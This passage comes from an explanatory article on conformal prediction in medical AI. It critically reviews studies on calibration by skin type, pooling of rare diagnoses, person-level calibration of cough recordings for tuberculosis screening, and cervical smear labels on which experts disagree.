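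Guaranteeing coverage for each individual would not solve the problem. Vovk proved that, unless patients with identical data can recur, a program with this guarantee for every possible population would have to include each diagnosis with probability at least 1 − ε for almost every patient. With two diagnoses and ε = 10%, at least 80% of patients would get both. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance which groups to protect and calibrate each separately.

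Lu and colleagues tried this on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, grouped by the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from lightest to darkest. They compared pooled calibration with separate calibration for each type:

| Tolerated error ε | Coverage gap, pooled → separate | Set-size gap, pooled → separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 → 2.4 points | 3.5 → 9.7 diagnoses |
| 30% | 4.8 → 3.7 points | 2.4 → 5.6 diagnoses |
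| 50% | 5.9 → 4.5 points | 1.4 → 2.8 diagnoses |

They describe each gap as the average difference between pairs of skin types, but their formula divides by the number of types instead of the number of pairs. With six types, this makes each gap 2.5 times the actual average. The error does not affect the comparison between the two methods.

At ε = 10%, separate calibration hardly changed the coverage gap between skin types and nearly tripled the difference in set size. The lightest and darkest skin types had the largest sets. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because malignant lesions are more common in the lightest type and the darkest type had too few images, about 4% of the total. Separate calibration can give patients with dark skin the same coverage as everyone else, but their doctors get larger sets, which are less useful. More training images of dark skin would address the cause of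 these larger sets.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) proposes conformal prediction as a measure of fairness. They applied a pre-trained Google network for skin images to one collection from mostly white patients and another from Asian patients, with a coverage target of 80%. In the first collection, the true condition was among the two most probable labels in the prediction set between 80% and 100% of the time for men and women in three age groups. In the Asian collection, the figure was roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the condition.

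These figures do not establish fairness. They are not coverage rates for each group, and a range from 80% to 100% allows large differences between groups. They are also hard to reconcile with the reported overall coverage, which closely matched 80%. The first two labels of a set cannot include the true label more often than the whole set does, so the researchers may have counted the classifier's top two labels whether or not the set contained them. The comparison by ethnicity has a further problem because the two collections cover different conditions and come from different hospitals.

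### Pooling related rare diagnoses

Rare diseases are the hardest subgroup because there may be too few patients for separate calibration. Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, studied the extreme case of predicting a patient's main discharge diagnosis from the admission notes, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The largest version of the task has 1,054 possible diagnoses. Only about 313 of these appeared in a calibration set of 1,000 patients, and few of those had ten or more patients.

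Their method calibrates a diagnosis separately if it has at least ten calibration patients. Otherwise it borrows a cutoff from a larger group of related diagnoses. Rheumatic chorea, a movement disorder that can follow rheumatic fever, has three patients in their example, so it takes its cutoff from 32 patients with rheumatic diseases. The larger groups can be body systems or levels of severity. The target was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 random calibration sets:

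| Calibration | Coverage, 10 or more calibration patients | Coverage, fewer than 10 | Coverage, all diagnoses | Diagnoses per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 98.2% | 79.3% | 61.7% | 28 |
| Class-conditional | 92.6% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 21 |
| Related diagnoses, by severity | 92.6% | 80.6% | 64.0% | 34 |
| Related diagnoses, by body system | 92.6% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 68 |

(Coverage here is the average over diagnoses, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. The column for all diagnoses includes some without any test patients, which may lower its figures.)

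Papaioannou and colleagues emphasize the improvement over class-conditional calibration, but they used a nonstandard version of that method. At ε = 10%, the standard formula cannot exclude a diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration patients, so every such diagnosis should have 100% coverage. Their version had 62.6%, apparently because the program used the highest score as the cutoff and left out diagnoses with no calibration patients. On average, such a cutoff covers only half of new patients when there is one calibration patient and three quarters when there are three. The standard method would keep its guarantee but list roughly 1,000 diagnoses for every patient.

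Pooled calibration is therefore the fairer comparison. For diagnoses with one to nine calibration patients, grouping by body system raised coverage by 3.3 points, still short of 90%, and more than doubled the size of the prediction sets. A simpler method adds diagnoses to the set until their rescaled probabilities total 90%, but it does not guarantee coverage. It reached 64.5% coverage over all diagnoses, with 35 diagnoses per set. Grouping diagnoses by the similarity of their scores, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* does, was no better than pooling, because nearly all the diagnoses were too rare to assign to a group.

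The group guarantee has the same weakness as other shared cutoffs. The method computes the borrowed cutoff from all patients in the group but applies it only to the rare diagnoses, which may fit worse than the common ones. With 34 to 68 diagnoses per set, hardly any prediction would be certain. Sets this large may remind a doctor of a rare disease, but they are not a sound basis for deciding which patients skip review.

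### Several coughs from one person

The Beta distribution depends on the number of independent cases, which a hospital can easily overcount. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) uses 9,772 half-second recordings from 1,105 people in seven countries, or about nine coughs per person. If 100 people in a calibration set contribute 900 coughs, coverage should be within about two points of the target, according to the table for single calibration sets. But one person's coughs tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify. In the extreme case where all of each person's coughs get the same score, the set has only 100 independent cases, and coverage could be six points too low.

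Counting each cough separately would also make the guarantee apply to a random cough, and people with many recordings would count more than people with few. Because clinics make decisions about people, George Kafentzis and Efstratios Selisios, who ran the study, averaged the probabilities of each person's coughs and calibrated on one score per person. They also kept each person's recordings in a single group, so that no one contributed to both calibration and testing. They did not test the method with coughs counted separately, so we don't know how much error that would have caused in these data.

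Calibrated by person, coverage was close to the target. These are the results for logistic regression, the simpler of their two classifiers:

| Input | Target | Coverage | Referral rate | Certain-error rate, from coverage | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coughs | 90% | 90% | 44% | about 18% | 22% |
| Coughs | 95% | 95% | 64% | about 14% | 17% |
| Coughs and clinical data | 90% | 91% | 32% | about 13% | 16% |
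| Coughs and clinical data | 95% | 96% | 51% | about 8% | 8% |

The average set sizes imply that no set was empty, so the certain-error rate can be calculated from coverage and the share of single-label sets. Most of the reported error rates are higher than the calculated ones because the researchers scored a separate yes-or-no prediction, which has its own probability threshold, instead of the label in the set. The two can disagree. For example, a person with a 30% probability of tuberculosis might get the set {no tuberculosis} but a "yes" from the separate prediction. A clinic that uses both outputs needs a rule for such conflicts.

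Adding clinical data such as age, weight and symptoms reduced referrals and errors, and had more effect than the choice of classifier. But the study pooled calibration, and most participants did not have tuberculosis. It does not report coverage separately for those with the disease, so the overall figures could hide a high rate of missed cases.

### When experts disagree about the label

All these coverage figures assume that each patient has one correct label. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Misgina Tsighe Hagos and colleagues examined what happens when experts disagree. They used images of cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya, divided into small tiles. Four experts each labelled 438 test tiles as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect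 agreement). The researchers took the majority label as the truth and tested three nonconformity scores with three networks.

At a 95% target, the sets contained the majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, but they matched the experts' full list of labels for only 18% to 34%. On average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones that no expert had chosen. The sets also left out 21% to 32% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen. The conformal guarantee allows both faults because it requires only that the set contain the one label that counts as true.

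Hagos and colleagues conclude that the sets reliably cover the true class, but this does not hold for the most common score, one minus the probability. Its coverage was below the target for all three networks at every level:

| Target | Coverage, one minus the probability | Coverage, summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89–93% | 94–96% |
| 90% | 81–86% | 91–94% |
| 85% | 75–79% | 89–92% |
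| 80% | 68–71% | 86–89% |

With 1,441 calibration tiles, coverage would normally stay within two or three points of the target. But the 438 test tiles came from only 25 slides, so they amount to far fewer independent cases. They also included more high-grade changes, 8.9% compared with 3.6% of the calibration tiles. Either could explain part of the shortfall. The summed score met most of its targets, but its sets were larger, averaging about 2.1 of the four labels at the 95% level compared with 1.7.

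Set size was a better guide to ambiguous tiles than to unfamiliar ones. For 58% to 93% of tiles, depending on the network and the score, the set contained as many labels as the experts had used. The sets grew for only one of the three networks when the researchers added noise to the images, and for only one, a different network, when they substituted images of bone marrow.
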